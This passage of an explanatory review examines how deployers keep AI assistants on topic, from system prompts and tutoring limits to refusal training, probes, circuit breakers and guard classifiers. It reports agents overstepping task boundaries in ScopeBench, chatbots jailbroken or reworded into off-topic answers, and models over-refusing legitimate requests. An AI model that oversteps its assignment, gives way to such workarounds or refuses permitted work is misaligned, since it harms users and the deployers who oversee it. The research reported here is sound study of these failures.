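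Liu and colleagues then tested a more elaborate reminder. With every student message, their software sent the model the teacher's original prompt, a list of what the teacher expected from the student and six further instructions, one of which was to respect the teacher's boundaries. Each of 200 college students talked to one of the ten most-used chatbots, half with the reminders and half without. Forbidden behaviour occurred in 12.1% of conversations without the reminders and 5.0% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 1.0 to 13.2 percentage points, so the reminders probably help, but by an uncertain amount.

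Instructions also fail to restrain agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot with 30 tasks, tested whether agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment when crossing them would help reach the goal. Depending on the model, agents crossed them in an estimated 13.3% to 65.6% of runs. How well a model kept to its limits was separate from how capable it was. An agent that oversteps has taken an action it was told not to take, which can matter much more than an off-topic answer.

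### Whether a stray answer matters

Lei and colleagues think that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has "fundamentally lost control", and that its more serious rules may fail too.

Their best evidence is a two-step test with a human resources assistant. They first sent each model an off-topic question, reworded so that it was likely to answer, and then asked more off-topic questions in the same conversation. After answering the first question, Llama-3.3 70B refused 52.99% of plain questions, down from 99.60%, and 2.79% of reworded ones, down from 68.92%. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of plain questions, but only 29.17% of reworded ones, down from 92.92%. Gemma-3 27B refused slightly more plain questions and far fewer reworded ones.

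One slip clearly makes others more likely. This may simply be because a language model continues the text in front of it, and after a slip that text includes an example of the assistant answering an off-topic question. If so, starting a new conversation would remove the effect. The second round contained only harmless exam questions, so the test can't show whether a slip makes a model more likely to break a serious rule, such as the one against collecting passwords.

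Claude 3.5 Haiku's results also count against the claim. It answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions, which should mean that it had completely lost control, yet it refused 78% of the reworded ones. It may have treated exam questions as harmless when they were asked openly but as suspicious when they were disguised.

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a wrong answer about fares, a subject it was meant to handle. Lei and colleagues also cite this case as the kind of liability that a loss of control could lead to, but a chatbot with a perfect score on OffTopicEval could have given him the same wrong answer.

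The known cases of service bots going off topic have mostly caused embarrassment. In January 2024, the parcel company DPD's chatbot wrote a poem about its own shortcomings and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). Sierra, a start-up that supplies chatbots, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got Gap's bot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany, according to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*.

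Other users want free computing. In March 2026, people noticed that Chipotle's ordering bot would write Python. That same month, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* described how Amazon's shopping assistant answered an unrelated technical question. Amazon lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet among the models behind the assistant, so its users may have been getting free answers from a model that others pay for. Later that month, CX Foundation (2026), a trade publication, wrote that Chipotle had tightened its bot's restrictions but Amazon had not.

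Sources disagree about how much this costs. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), a report on CIO.com, warns of higher bills and of "denial of wallet" attacks, in which someone floods a pay-as-you-go service with requests. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a column published the next day, replies that such requests may be rare and cheap, and that every proposed remedy has major downsides. The column gives no figures, but the law professor who spoke to Gizmodo also thought the coding had not meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs.

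People who want large amounts of free computing mostly seem to look for it outside single-subject assistants. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI access for other uses, 93.0% of them created in 2026. About half of the projects used at least one of four general chat products: DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT.

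For a restaurant or a shop, a stray answer usually does little harm, and a strict prompt that turns away customers could easily do more. A bank has more reason to worry. BankHelper's prompt bans unrelated entertainment and the disclosure of account details in the same list, and the model receives both rules as text. If customers can persuade the model to break one rule, the bank shouldn't rely on the other. The bank can protect account details by never giving the assistant access to them, so that a customer who gets it to talk about religion still can't get it to disclose them.

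If an answer costs one cent, 1,000 curious visitors who ask one question each cost the deployer $10, but a program that sends a million requests costs $10,000. Capping requests per user would limit that expense without anyone having to decide what counts as off-topic. Capping the length of answers, one of the remedies in the CIO.com report, is riskier. The column gives the hypothetical example of a diner who has booked a table for 12, pastes in everyone's dietary needs and asks the restaurant's bot to go through the ingredients of the whole menu. That request would use a lot of computing, but the restaurant should want its bot to answer questions like it.

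## A mathematics tutor that withholds the answer

Unlike a restaurant's bot, a mathematics tutor can leave its intended domain without changing the subject. Its job is to help students learn to solve problems, and giving them the complete solution can defeat that purpose. The limit therefore has to block an answer that is on topic, correct and what many users want. The implicit answers in Bo, Wan and Anderson's trial made people work out a single recommendation, whereas a tutor has to withhold solutions throughout a conversation, even if the student has ten exercises due the next day.

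Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested such a tutor at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Their 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The new title is more accurate because only one of the two tools they tested did harm.

### One chat window, two prompts

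Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards grades, so students had a reason to get the practice problems right as well as to learn from them.

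The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three groups, as far as the timetable allowed. The control group practised with the textbook and course notes. The other two groups also had laptops with a chat window that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The window looked the same in both groups, and only the system prompt differed.

In the ordinary version, GPT Base, the prompt contained the practice problem and instructed the model to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for an answer usually got one.

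The prompt for GPT Tutor was much longer. It instructed the model to ask what the student had already tried, to start by giving as little information as possible and to go no further than the next step. It also instructed the model not to give the full solution or discuss other subjects.

Teachers wrote the rest of this prompt separately for each problem. One problem asked for the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers gave the model the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. They also listed likely difficulties and how to respond to them. If a student hadn't started, they told the model to ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student thought the slope was 2, they told it to warn the student that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope, which is 2/3.

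GPT-4 needed the teachers' solutions. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Without the solutions, GPT Tutor could easily have hinted at a wrong answer or told students that their correct answer was wrong.

### Practice scores and exam scores

The table shows average scores out of 100. For the two AI groups, each score is the control group's average plus the researchers' estimate of the effect, adjusted for earlier grades, teachers and other differences.

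| Group | Practice score | Compared with no AI | Exam score | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | | 32.1 | |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | +48% | 26.7 | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +127% | 31.7 | −1% |

The 17% loss is statistically significant but imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 30%, and a simpler comparison without the adjustments, which the researchers had planned in advance, puts the loss at about 11%. The interval for GPT Tutor runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. The limit prevented most or all of the harm, but the exam did not show that students with GPT Tutor learned more than students with a textbook.

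A company that counted only solved exercises would call GPT Base a success, and would need to give students an exam without the tool to find out otherwise. GPT Tutor looks excellent on the exercises, but on the exam it appears only to do no harm.

Although GPT Tutor withholds answers, students solved far more practice exercises with it than with GPT Base. This seems to be because GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions. In a separate analysis that accounted for GPT Base's errors, its estimated benefit was 36 points on problems it always got right, about the same as GPT Tutor's 34. GPT Tutor's lead came from the problems that GPT Base got wrong. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, so students would now probably do at least as well in practice with an ordinary chatbot as with the tutor, and anyone who counted only exercises would see withholding the answer as purely a drawback.

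An ordinary chatbot that made no errors might still harm learning, but this is less certain. Bastani and colleagues think it would, because students used GPT Base as a "crutch". If its errors had misled students, they should have done worse on exam problems when its method for the matching practice problem was wrong, but the difference was not significant. Its arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. Students could have caught those slips by reading closely, so they seem to have been copying. But in the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on error-free problems was 3.5 points, which is not significantly different from zero. Copying is probably the main cause of the harm, and errors may have contributed.

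The experiment also can't show the separate effects of the two parts of GPT Tutor's prompt, the teachers' solutions and the instruction to withhold answers, because it didn't test either one alone.

### How students used the two versions

Students with GPT Base mostly tried to get the answer. In the last session, they asked for it outright in 36% of their first messages about a problem and just repeated the question in another 26%. Students with GPT Tutor changed their habits over the four sessions, and by the last one their most common first message was an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help (22%). They also sent more messages and spent 13% more time with the tool.

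Neither group judged its own learning well. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better, and said they would give up about 3.7 more minutes of exam time than the control group to have the AI's help. A school that relied on student surveys would miss the harm from GPT Base and overrate GPT Tutor.

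### Trials since then

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated their review of research on AI in education in November 2026. They count 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection as strong causal evidence. They conclude that AI seems better for learning when it explains material or guides practice than when it produces the work, though neither use helps consistently. Most papers in the collection are preprints, and much of the evidence on students comes from universities, so it may not apply to schools.

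Several newer trials also found harm when AI does the work for people. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. Those who lost access to an AI after about ten minutes of use did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. A trial by Barcaui, included in the Stanford review, found a longer-lasting loss. Brazilian students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT needed 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

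But access to an ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 US undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. The students with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for those who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. Students chose how to use it, however, so the keener ones may have preferred explanations.

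Other trials cast doubt on whether withholding the answer helps. Cao and colleagues gave 199 US college students feedback from GPT-5. Those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. Among 241 German pupils, Fütterer and colleagues found no significant difference in learning between those who used an ordinary chatbot and those who used one with added study prompts. In the largest trial, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, 6,997 US pupils practised mathematics on a platform with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The tutor slowed pupils down, so those who had it completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test.

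Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the hints may explain why Bastani's result differs from Cao's. Teachers wrote the guidance for GPT Tutor, while an AI generated Cao's hints and eventually revealed the answer. Timing might also matter. GPT-5 gave feedback on tasks, so its students had presumably tried something before they saw the solution, whereas students with GPT Base could ask for the answer before trying the problem. If timing is the important difference, a tutor that still withholds the answer after an honest attempt is making a kind of false refusal. But the direct evidence for this is weak. A trial by Singh and colleagues with 97 graduate students found no significant learning benefit from requiring an attempt before AI use.

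In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) tested a tutor for mathematical proofs in a university course. As in earlier findings, coursework improved but exams did not. The tutor significantly improved homework, but according to the Stanford review it had no significant effect on exam scores.

A tutor built into a course can also do harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland randomly gave half of 30 instructors an AI tutor for their classes, which had 2,379 students in total. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with an exam loss of about 0.19 with GPT Base. Students with the tutor also used the course's online learning system much less, so the tutor may have displaced activities that taught them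 more.

### Leaving for another chatbot

Students in the Turkish experiment could not easily leave GPT Tutor for an unrestricted chatbot. The laptops opened directly onto the tool, and a teacher and a staff member watched the room to keep students off other websites. Nobody monitors students this way at home. A school leader quoted in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) said that nearly all his students already had Google's chatbot on their phones.

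Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, measured switching directly. They gave 132 students in a US programming course one of four tutors, all based on GPT-4o and instructed not to write complete solutions. Two gave brief, direct explanations, and the other two answered only with guiding questions. One of each kind could also see the problem and the student's code.

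Twenty students (15%) said they had used another chatbot. The rate was 23% for the tutor that could see the code but would only ask questions, and 9% to 15% for the other three. A difference this size could easily be due to chance in such small groups. Seventeen of the 20 complained of inadequate guidance, and one called the tutor "super rigid".

The true rate of switching is probably higher, because students reported their own behavior and earned course credit for a study that told them to use the tutor. The researchers also excluded anyone who didn't use it at all.

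A much larger set of data suggests that students take problems elsewhere when they can do so easily. According to FutureEd, the working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Rismanchian and colleagues, analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics practice platform. It compared plain-text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve graphs. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of solving text problems fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. The study couldn't see what students had open in another window, but it is hard to think of another reason why the declines would be limited to problems that are easy to paste.

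Many students don't need to switch, because a tutor may give them the answer if they reword the request or ask more bluntly. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that this has few social consequences for them. It is harder with a human tutor, who leads the conversation and to whom the student feels somewhat accountable. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analyses 500 conversations, in which 49.0% of students ignored the AI's guidance, 20.8% reworded their questions to avoid it and 18.3% asked directly for the answer. Such resistance was about as common on platforms with teaching limits as on one without them. The students in Bastani's study became more cooperative over time, but they were in a supervised classroom.

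A prompt alone may not be enough to enforce a firmer limit. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor in which ordinary software sets a maximum level of help for each reply, removes solution code and has a second model check risky replies. Each fix revealed a subtler way the tutor gave too much away. Once it stopped giving solutions, for example, it named the exact bug, which leaves the student with little to find.

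Other students never open the tutor. Khan Academy, an education non-profit, launched the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo in 2023. Its founder, Sal Khan, now says it was "a non-event" for many students because "they just didn't use it much", according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Teachers may be able to get students to use a tutor more. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an AI tutor called Goblins, for which teachers chose the problems. Half of 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with it. These students scored higher in mathematics at the end of the year, though they may have been more motivated to begin with.

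### Study modes in general chatbots

Companies that make general chatbots have added a similar limit to their own products. In 2025, OpenAI added Study Mode to ChatGPT, which responds with guiding questions and hints. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* noted that students could turn the mode on or off at any time. A student who wanted the answer could therefore turn it off and ask the same chatbot.

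About a year later, Study Mode disappeared from ChatGPT's ordinary menu. *Another death in the AI-in-education family*, a critical commentary, reports that users could still reach it, at least on the web, by typing a slash. OpenAI's head of learning research said that ChatGPT would instead automatically detect when students were trying to study and would then hold back answers.

In August 2026 OpenAI went further for younger users. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users automatically get a separate version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. This version can redirect teenagers to Study Mode if they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework, and teenagers or their parents can set hours when the mode is on by default. A default should reach many students who would never have looked for the setting, though not those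 whom the system misclassifies as adults.

There seem to be no published figures on how often students leave these modes. OpenAI says its early evaluation showed promising gains, and two trials in the Stanford review are encouraging. Among 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders, those who used Study Mode argued and reasoned better than those who got feedback from classmates or no intervention. In Sierra Leone, Google's equivalent, Guided Learning, raised the mathematics scores of 1,423 pupils by 0.258 standard deviations over eight weeks. But teachers there set the objectives and built the tool into lessons, and Google helped run the trial. Neither trial compared the study mode with the same chatbot in its ordinary mode, so the gains can't be credited to withholding answers.

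Google's own search engine has been one of the easiest ways around such limits. In July, Education Week (2026) reported that its AI Mode had answered every homework question from testers posing as children, without the pushback they sometimes got from Google's other Gemini apps. Google objected that the test used contrived queries. In November, it announced that it was bringing Guided Learning to Search and to Google Classroom, its platform for schools (Phillips, 2026). If Search also starts withholding answers, students who want a quick one will have to look a little harder for it, and some may decide that doing the exercise is easier.

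## Models trained to refuse everything outside one task

BankHelper and GPT Tutor both got their limits from a system prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company with access to the weights can train the refusals into the model instead. Yunis and colleagues at IBM compared several ways of doing this in a 2024 study, which they presented at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2026.

Scoping a model means making it refuse everything outside its domain without harming the answers inside that domain. Trainers can't list everything the public might ask a chatbot, so the model has to refuse even kinds of request it never saw in training.

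The researchers collected ten categories of requests, such as judging whether a film review is positive, summarising news articles and solving short maths problems. In each experiment, they trained a model to accept some categories and refuse others, and kept the rest for testing. Most experiments used 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to refuse. The main models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and IBM's Granite 7B, all small enough for a company to run itself.

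The baseline was a system prompt with instructions to answer only requests related to the accepted categories and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The trained models received the same prompt, so the study measures what training adds beyond the prompt.

### How the training works

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the examples pair in-domain requests with correct answers and all others with "I cannot answer that". Training then reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from producing those answers:

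L = L_gen + λ × L_rej

L_gen is high when the model assigns low probability to the correct in-domain answers, and L_rej is high when it assigns low probability to the refusals. Yunis and colleagues set λ to 1, so both terms count equally. A deployer who worried more about the model answering out-of-domain questions than about it refusing in-domain ones could raise λ.

*Preference training* uses two answers to each request, a better one and a worse one. For an in-domain request, the correct answer is better and the refusal is worse. For any other request it is the other way round. The team used a method known as direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the loss for each pair is

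L = −log σ(β × (r_better − r_worse))

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original model, so it rises as training makes that answer more likely. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap in r between the two answers widens, and a higher β keeps the new model closer to the original.

The *probe*, the small classifier that screens requests, does not change the language model. As the model reads a request, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the layer's *activations* or representation. The team averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens, joined the averages from all layers, and trained a small neural network to output "accept" or "reject" based on them.

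*Circuit breakers*, which Zou and colleagues originally designed to stop dangerous answers, change the representations themselves. The loss has one term for requests the model should accept and another for requests it should reject:

L_accept = ‖rep_old − rep_new‖²

L_reject = max(0, cos(rep_old, rep_new))

L = α(t) × L_accept + β(t) × L_reject

The first term is the squared distance between a request's representation in the original model and in the new one, so it grows whenever training moves the representation of an accepted request. In the second term, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at a right angle. The weights α and β change during training.

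Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose a request's representation starts at (1, 0) and training moves it to (0.6, 0.8). If the model should reject the request, the loss is 0.6, and a further move to (0, 1) would bring it to zero. If the model should accept the request, the same first move gives a loss of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, so training pushes the representation back to (1, 0).

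The later layers were not trained to process representations at this new angle, so the model typically repeats the same word instead of declining politely. Yunis and colleagues count such output as a refusal, but a business would want software that replaces it with a proper message.

The team also tried fine-tuning a model first and then adding circuit breakers.

### How well each method refused

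In one experiment, Mistral 7B had to accept six kinds of language task, including summaries, stories and dialogues. The refusal examples in its training data covered two other kinds, solving maths problems and working out the result of a described function. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy on some tasks and word overlap with a reference answer on others.

| Method | Quality | False refusals | Off-topic refused: kinds seen in training | Off-topic refused: unseen kinds |
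|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | – | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |

Every method did well on the kinds of request it had trained on. The fine-tuned model refused only 28% of requests of unseen kinds, worse than the 42% that the prompt achieved without training.

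The unseen requests came from only two categories, question answering and general requests, so these averages are rough. The general requests may have included some for stories or summaries, which this model should accept, so some of the apparent failures may have been correct answers.

The team then swapped the categories, so that the model had to accept the maths and function problems and refuse the six kinds of language task.

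| Method | Quality | False refusals | Off-topic refused: kinds seen in training | Off-topic refused: unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.15 | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 0.23 | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | – | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.14 | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.27 | 26% | 100% | 64% |

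Fine-tuning raised the quality of accepted answers in both experiments, probably because the model was trained on correct answers to the same kinds of task. The limit itself had little to do with this improvement. Circuit breakers leave the model's behaviour on accepted requests almost unchanged, including its mistakes. Their false refusal rates of 10% and 16% are the same as those of the prompt alone.

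Combining fine-tuning with circuit breakers only partly preserved the benefits of both in these two experiments, although Yunis and colleagues conclude that it often preserves them. The combination kept the higher quality of the two methods, but it recovered only about half of the circuit breakers' advantage on unseen requests in the first experiment and about a quarter in the second. In the second experiment it also refused 26% of legitimate requests, more than either method alone. Preference training looks better there because it refused only 1% of legitimate requests and more of the unseen ones, with only slightly lower quality.

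The BankHelper example had 990 legitimate requests and ten off-topic ones. With the same mix, but off-topic requests of an unseen kind, the probe from the first experiment would stop about nine off-topic requests and turn away 188 legitimate ones. Fine-tuning would stop only about three off-topic requests and turn away about ten legitimate ones. For a shop, fine-tuning is clearly the better of the two, even though it did worst on unseen requests.

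### Why varied refusals matter

Suppose a car dealer fine-tunes its bot to answer questions about cars, and every refusal in the training data is of a request for a recipe. The bot could learn to refuse everything except questions about cars, or it could learn to refuse only recipes. Both rules fit the examples, so nothing in the training favours the one the dealer wants. If the examples also include refusals of requests for poems, homework help, football scores and Python scripts, refusing everything except questions about cars becomes a simpler rule than listing each forbidden subject.

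All of that model's training refusals were for maths and functions, while its accepted examples covered many kinds of ordinary language. Unseen questions in ordinary language looked more like the accepted examples, which probably explains the 28%. In the second experiment, the training data included six kinds of refusal, and fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for unseen requests from 28% to 52%. The accepted tasks also changed between the two experiments, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the variety of refusals made the difference.

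To test variety more directly, Yunis and colleagues ran a separate set of experiments in which they increased the number of rejected categories but kept the total at 2,048 requests, so each category had fewer examples. Fine-tuning became much better at refusing unseen requests as variety increased. Circuit breakers did relatively better with few categories, and sometimes got worse as the team added more.

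The researchers suggest that turning a few kinds of representation to a right angle is easier than turning many. That would explain why circuit breakers work less well on varied data, but not why training on one kind of rejected request makes a model refuse other kinds. Perhaps off-topic requests share some features in the model's representations, so turning one group also turns the others, but the researchers didn't test this.

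The combined method again had mixed results. It worked well for a model meant only to work out functions, with both few and many rejected categories, but it did poorly on unseen requests for a model meant only to summarise until the rejected examples were quite varied.

A company can usually collect varied off-topic requests easily, since almost anything qualifies. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied requests are hard to collect.

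### Workarounds and model size

The team also tried seven kinds of workaround on Mistral 7B, all of which changed only the text the user sends. The system prompt and fine-tuning held up poorly, and preference training often failed. Probes and circuit breakers, with or without fine-tuning first, held up best, although the probe again refused many legitimate requests. One workaround appeared to defeat every method, but most of its answers were generic or unreadable, so a user would have gained little. The team tested one of the strongest workarounds on only ten requests per category because it required so many resources.

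Changes inside the models may explain the difference. Fine-tuning and preference training altered the representations mainly at the end of a request, while circuit breakers altered them throughout. A limit that depends on the last few tokens may be easier to bypass than one spread over the whole request. Even so, the researchers write that none of the methods is "even close to perfect".

The team compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally did better. Probes did badly on the smallest, possibly because small models pack information too tightly for a simple classifier to separate. Delcourt and colleagues had more success with probes on Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, distinguishing science and mathematics questions from others with over 90% accuracy. But that figure is for the best layers, and school subjects may be easy to tell apart.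 The two models also answered only 33% and 48% of the science and mathematics questions correctly before any changes, so wrong answers would have been a bigger problem than straying off topic for a tool built on them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on a leading model. The best models in OffTopicEval already refused nearly all off-topic questions with only a system prompt, so training would add much less. Training is most useful for a company that runs a small open-weight model on its own computers, because such models follow prompts less reliably.

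### Where the border runs

Many real requests are harder to classify than a film review or a maths problem because they fall close to the edge of a domain. In an example that Lei and colleagues gave to the model that sorted questions for OffTopicEval, the assistant covers children's nutrition and the question is about diagnosing diabetes in adults. The question scores 3 on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (clearly in the domain). A parent might have a good reason to ask it, and no training method can determine whether the company's assistant should answer.

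Yunis and colleagues trained models to accept a single task, such as summarising news, and refuse closely related ones, such as summarising other kinds of text. Most methods worked when the training data included refusals of the related tasks, and circuit breakers and probes often worked even without them. But when the only refusals in the training data were of other summarising tasks, circuit breakers did very poorly at refusing unrelated requests, while preference training did well. Deployers with a narrow set of refusal examples therefore can't assume that circuit breakers will work.

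Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, found that the distance between domains matters. Their method is activation steering with a switch. Software compares a request's activations with a pattern typical of the allowed domain, and adds a set of numbers that triggers a refusal if the match is too weak:

h′ = h + f × α × v

Here h is the activations, v is the pattern for refusing and α is its strength. The switch f is 1 if the request doesn't match the domain and 0 if it does. Models using this method also refused kinds of request absent from the data used to set it up, such as questions about gambling and financial advice. The method worked better for domains whose requests differed more in meaning from other requests. For example, a model limited to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one limited to legal opinions.

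*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements near the border between requests a model should refuse and those it should answer. The researchers wanted Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. This limit is narrower than refusing everything outside one task, but it raises the same difficulty. Training only on refusals, about 40,000 of them, raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but also raised it from 2% to 74% for 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

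Qwen was trained without any examples of requests to answer, and it refused too much. The fine-tuned Mistral model had the opposite problem, answering too much after training on too few kinds of refusal. In both cases, the training examples left much of the boundary between what to answer and what to refuse undefined.

Adding about 5,000 ordinary requests with answers to the training data helped. In one pair of runs, the model refused 15.2% of the harmless requests after training on answers from an outside dataset, and 5.2% after training on answers that Qwen itself had written. The outside answers had also not been checked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' source.

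The most precise remedy was to write pairs of requests on the same subject, one manipulative and one legitimate. López-Ávila and colleagues tested this on 1,539 new pairs. Adding the legitimate requests to the training data cut false refusals near the border between the two kinds from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also lowered refusals of manipulative requests from 91.9% to 87.7%. A children's nutrition company could similarly pair questions about children with questions about adults, once it had decided which ones to answer.

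### A new limit for every deployment

A car dealer that later wants its bot to discuss insurance can edit a system prompt in a minute. If it has trained the limit into the model, it has to collect new examples, train again and test the result, then repeat that work when it moves to a newer model. Probes and circuit breakers also require access to a model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

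The training can require little data and compute. Yunis and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen, and most of their methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Circuit breakers were the exception, because small changes in training length caused large swings in performance and the best layers to target differed between models.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, had less success fine-tuning on a small amount of data. They trained four image-and-text models to answer questions on only one school subject, using 200 examples from that subject and 200 from outside it. The models refused between 7.5% and 100% of questions on other subjects, depending on the model and subject. One model limited to art theory also refused 46.5% of the art theory questions it should have answered.

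Their own method trains a small separate network to adjust the activations for each request. With it, the models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of questions on other subjects and at most 10.5% of legitimate ones. One term in the training loss keeps the average adjustment for legitimate requests at a right angle to the average adjustment for other requests. Without this term, one model refused 80.5% to 100% of legitimate questions, depending on the subject. The researchers drew their training and test questions from the same datasets, so the method may do worse on kinds of request it has never seen. It also needs a new network for every subject.

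Another option is to train a model once to obey whatever limit is in its prompt. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) describes a 43-billion-parameter model trained on dialogues in several domains to ignore distracting questions. The researchers left banking out of the training data, then tested the model on artificially generated banking dialogues, where it recognised at least 98% of the distractions. Real customers may be less predictable, but the result suggests that a new deployment could need only a new prompt.

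Such a model may still depend on its prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learned to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Half of its training prompts contained an instruction to do so. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Refusing an off-topic request is a different task, but a deployer who trains a model with a system prompt shouldn't assume that it will still refuse without that prompt. Yunis and colleagues kept the prompt throughout, so their results don't show whether the refusals depend on it.

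Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose using one model for many deployments and turning down part of its internal computation for each request. They split a layer's table of weights W into the product of two smaller tables, B and A. A setting g determines how much of them the model uses:

W(g) = B_g × A_g

B_g contains the first g columns of B, and A_g contains the first g rows of A. Lowering g narrows the range of computations the model can perform, and raising it restores them without retraining. The researchers lowered g only in selected parts of a half-billion-parameter model, which made it worse at chemistry, or at chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects.

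A model in this state may still answer a chemistry question badly instead of refusing it, and for a customer, a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. Something also has to decide whether each request is in the domain and choose the setting accordingly. The model still contains the full weights, unlike one trained without the knowledge of a domain, and Rauba and colleagues warn that users may be able to recover the suppressed abilities through persistent prompting or further training.

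## Separate classifiers that check requests and answers

A guard classifier is separate from the main model, so a company can add one to check requests or answers without retraining that model. Anthropic has published two detailed studies of the guard classifiers it built for its Claude models. Unlike BankHelper, which was meant to refuse everything except banking, Claude may discuss almost anything. The classifiers block only information that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

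### From written rules to a classifier

The first study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. The researchers call this list a constitution, but it is not the document that describes how Claude should behave. In the version for chemical weapons, forbidden content includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes school chemistry and common medications.

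A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each entry. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known tricks, so the classifiers see the same content in many forms. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples. Adding examples from the allowed list made the classifiers over 40% more robust. López-Ávila and colleagues similarly found that Qwen needed training examples from both sides of the border.

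One classifier reads the request before Claude answers. A second reads the answer while Claude writes it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer midway. Training reduces the loss

L = λ × L_text + Σ L_t

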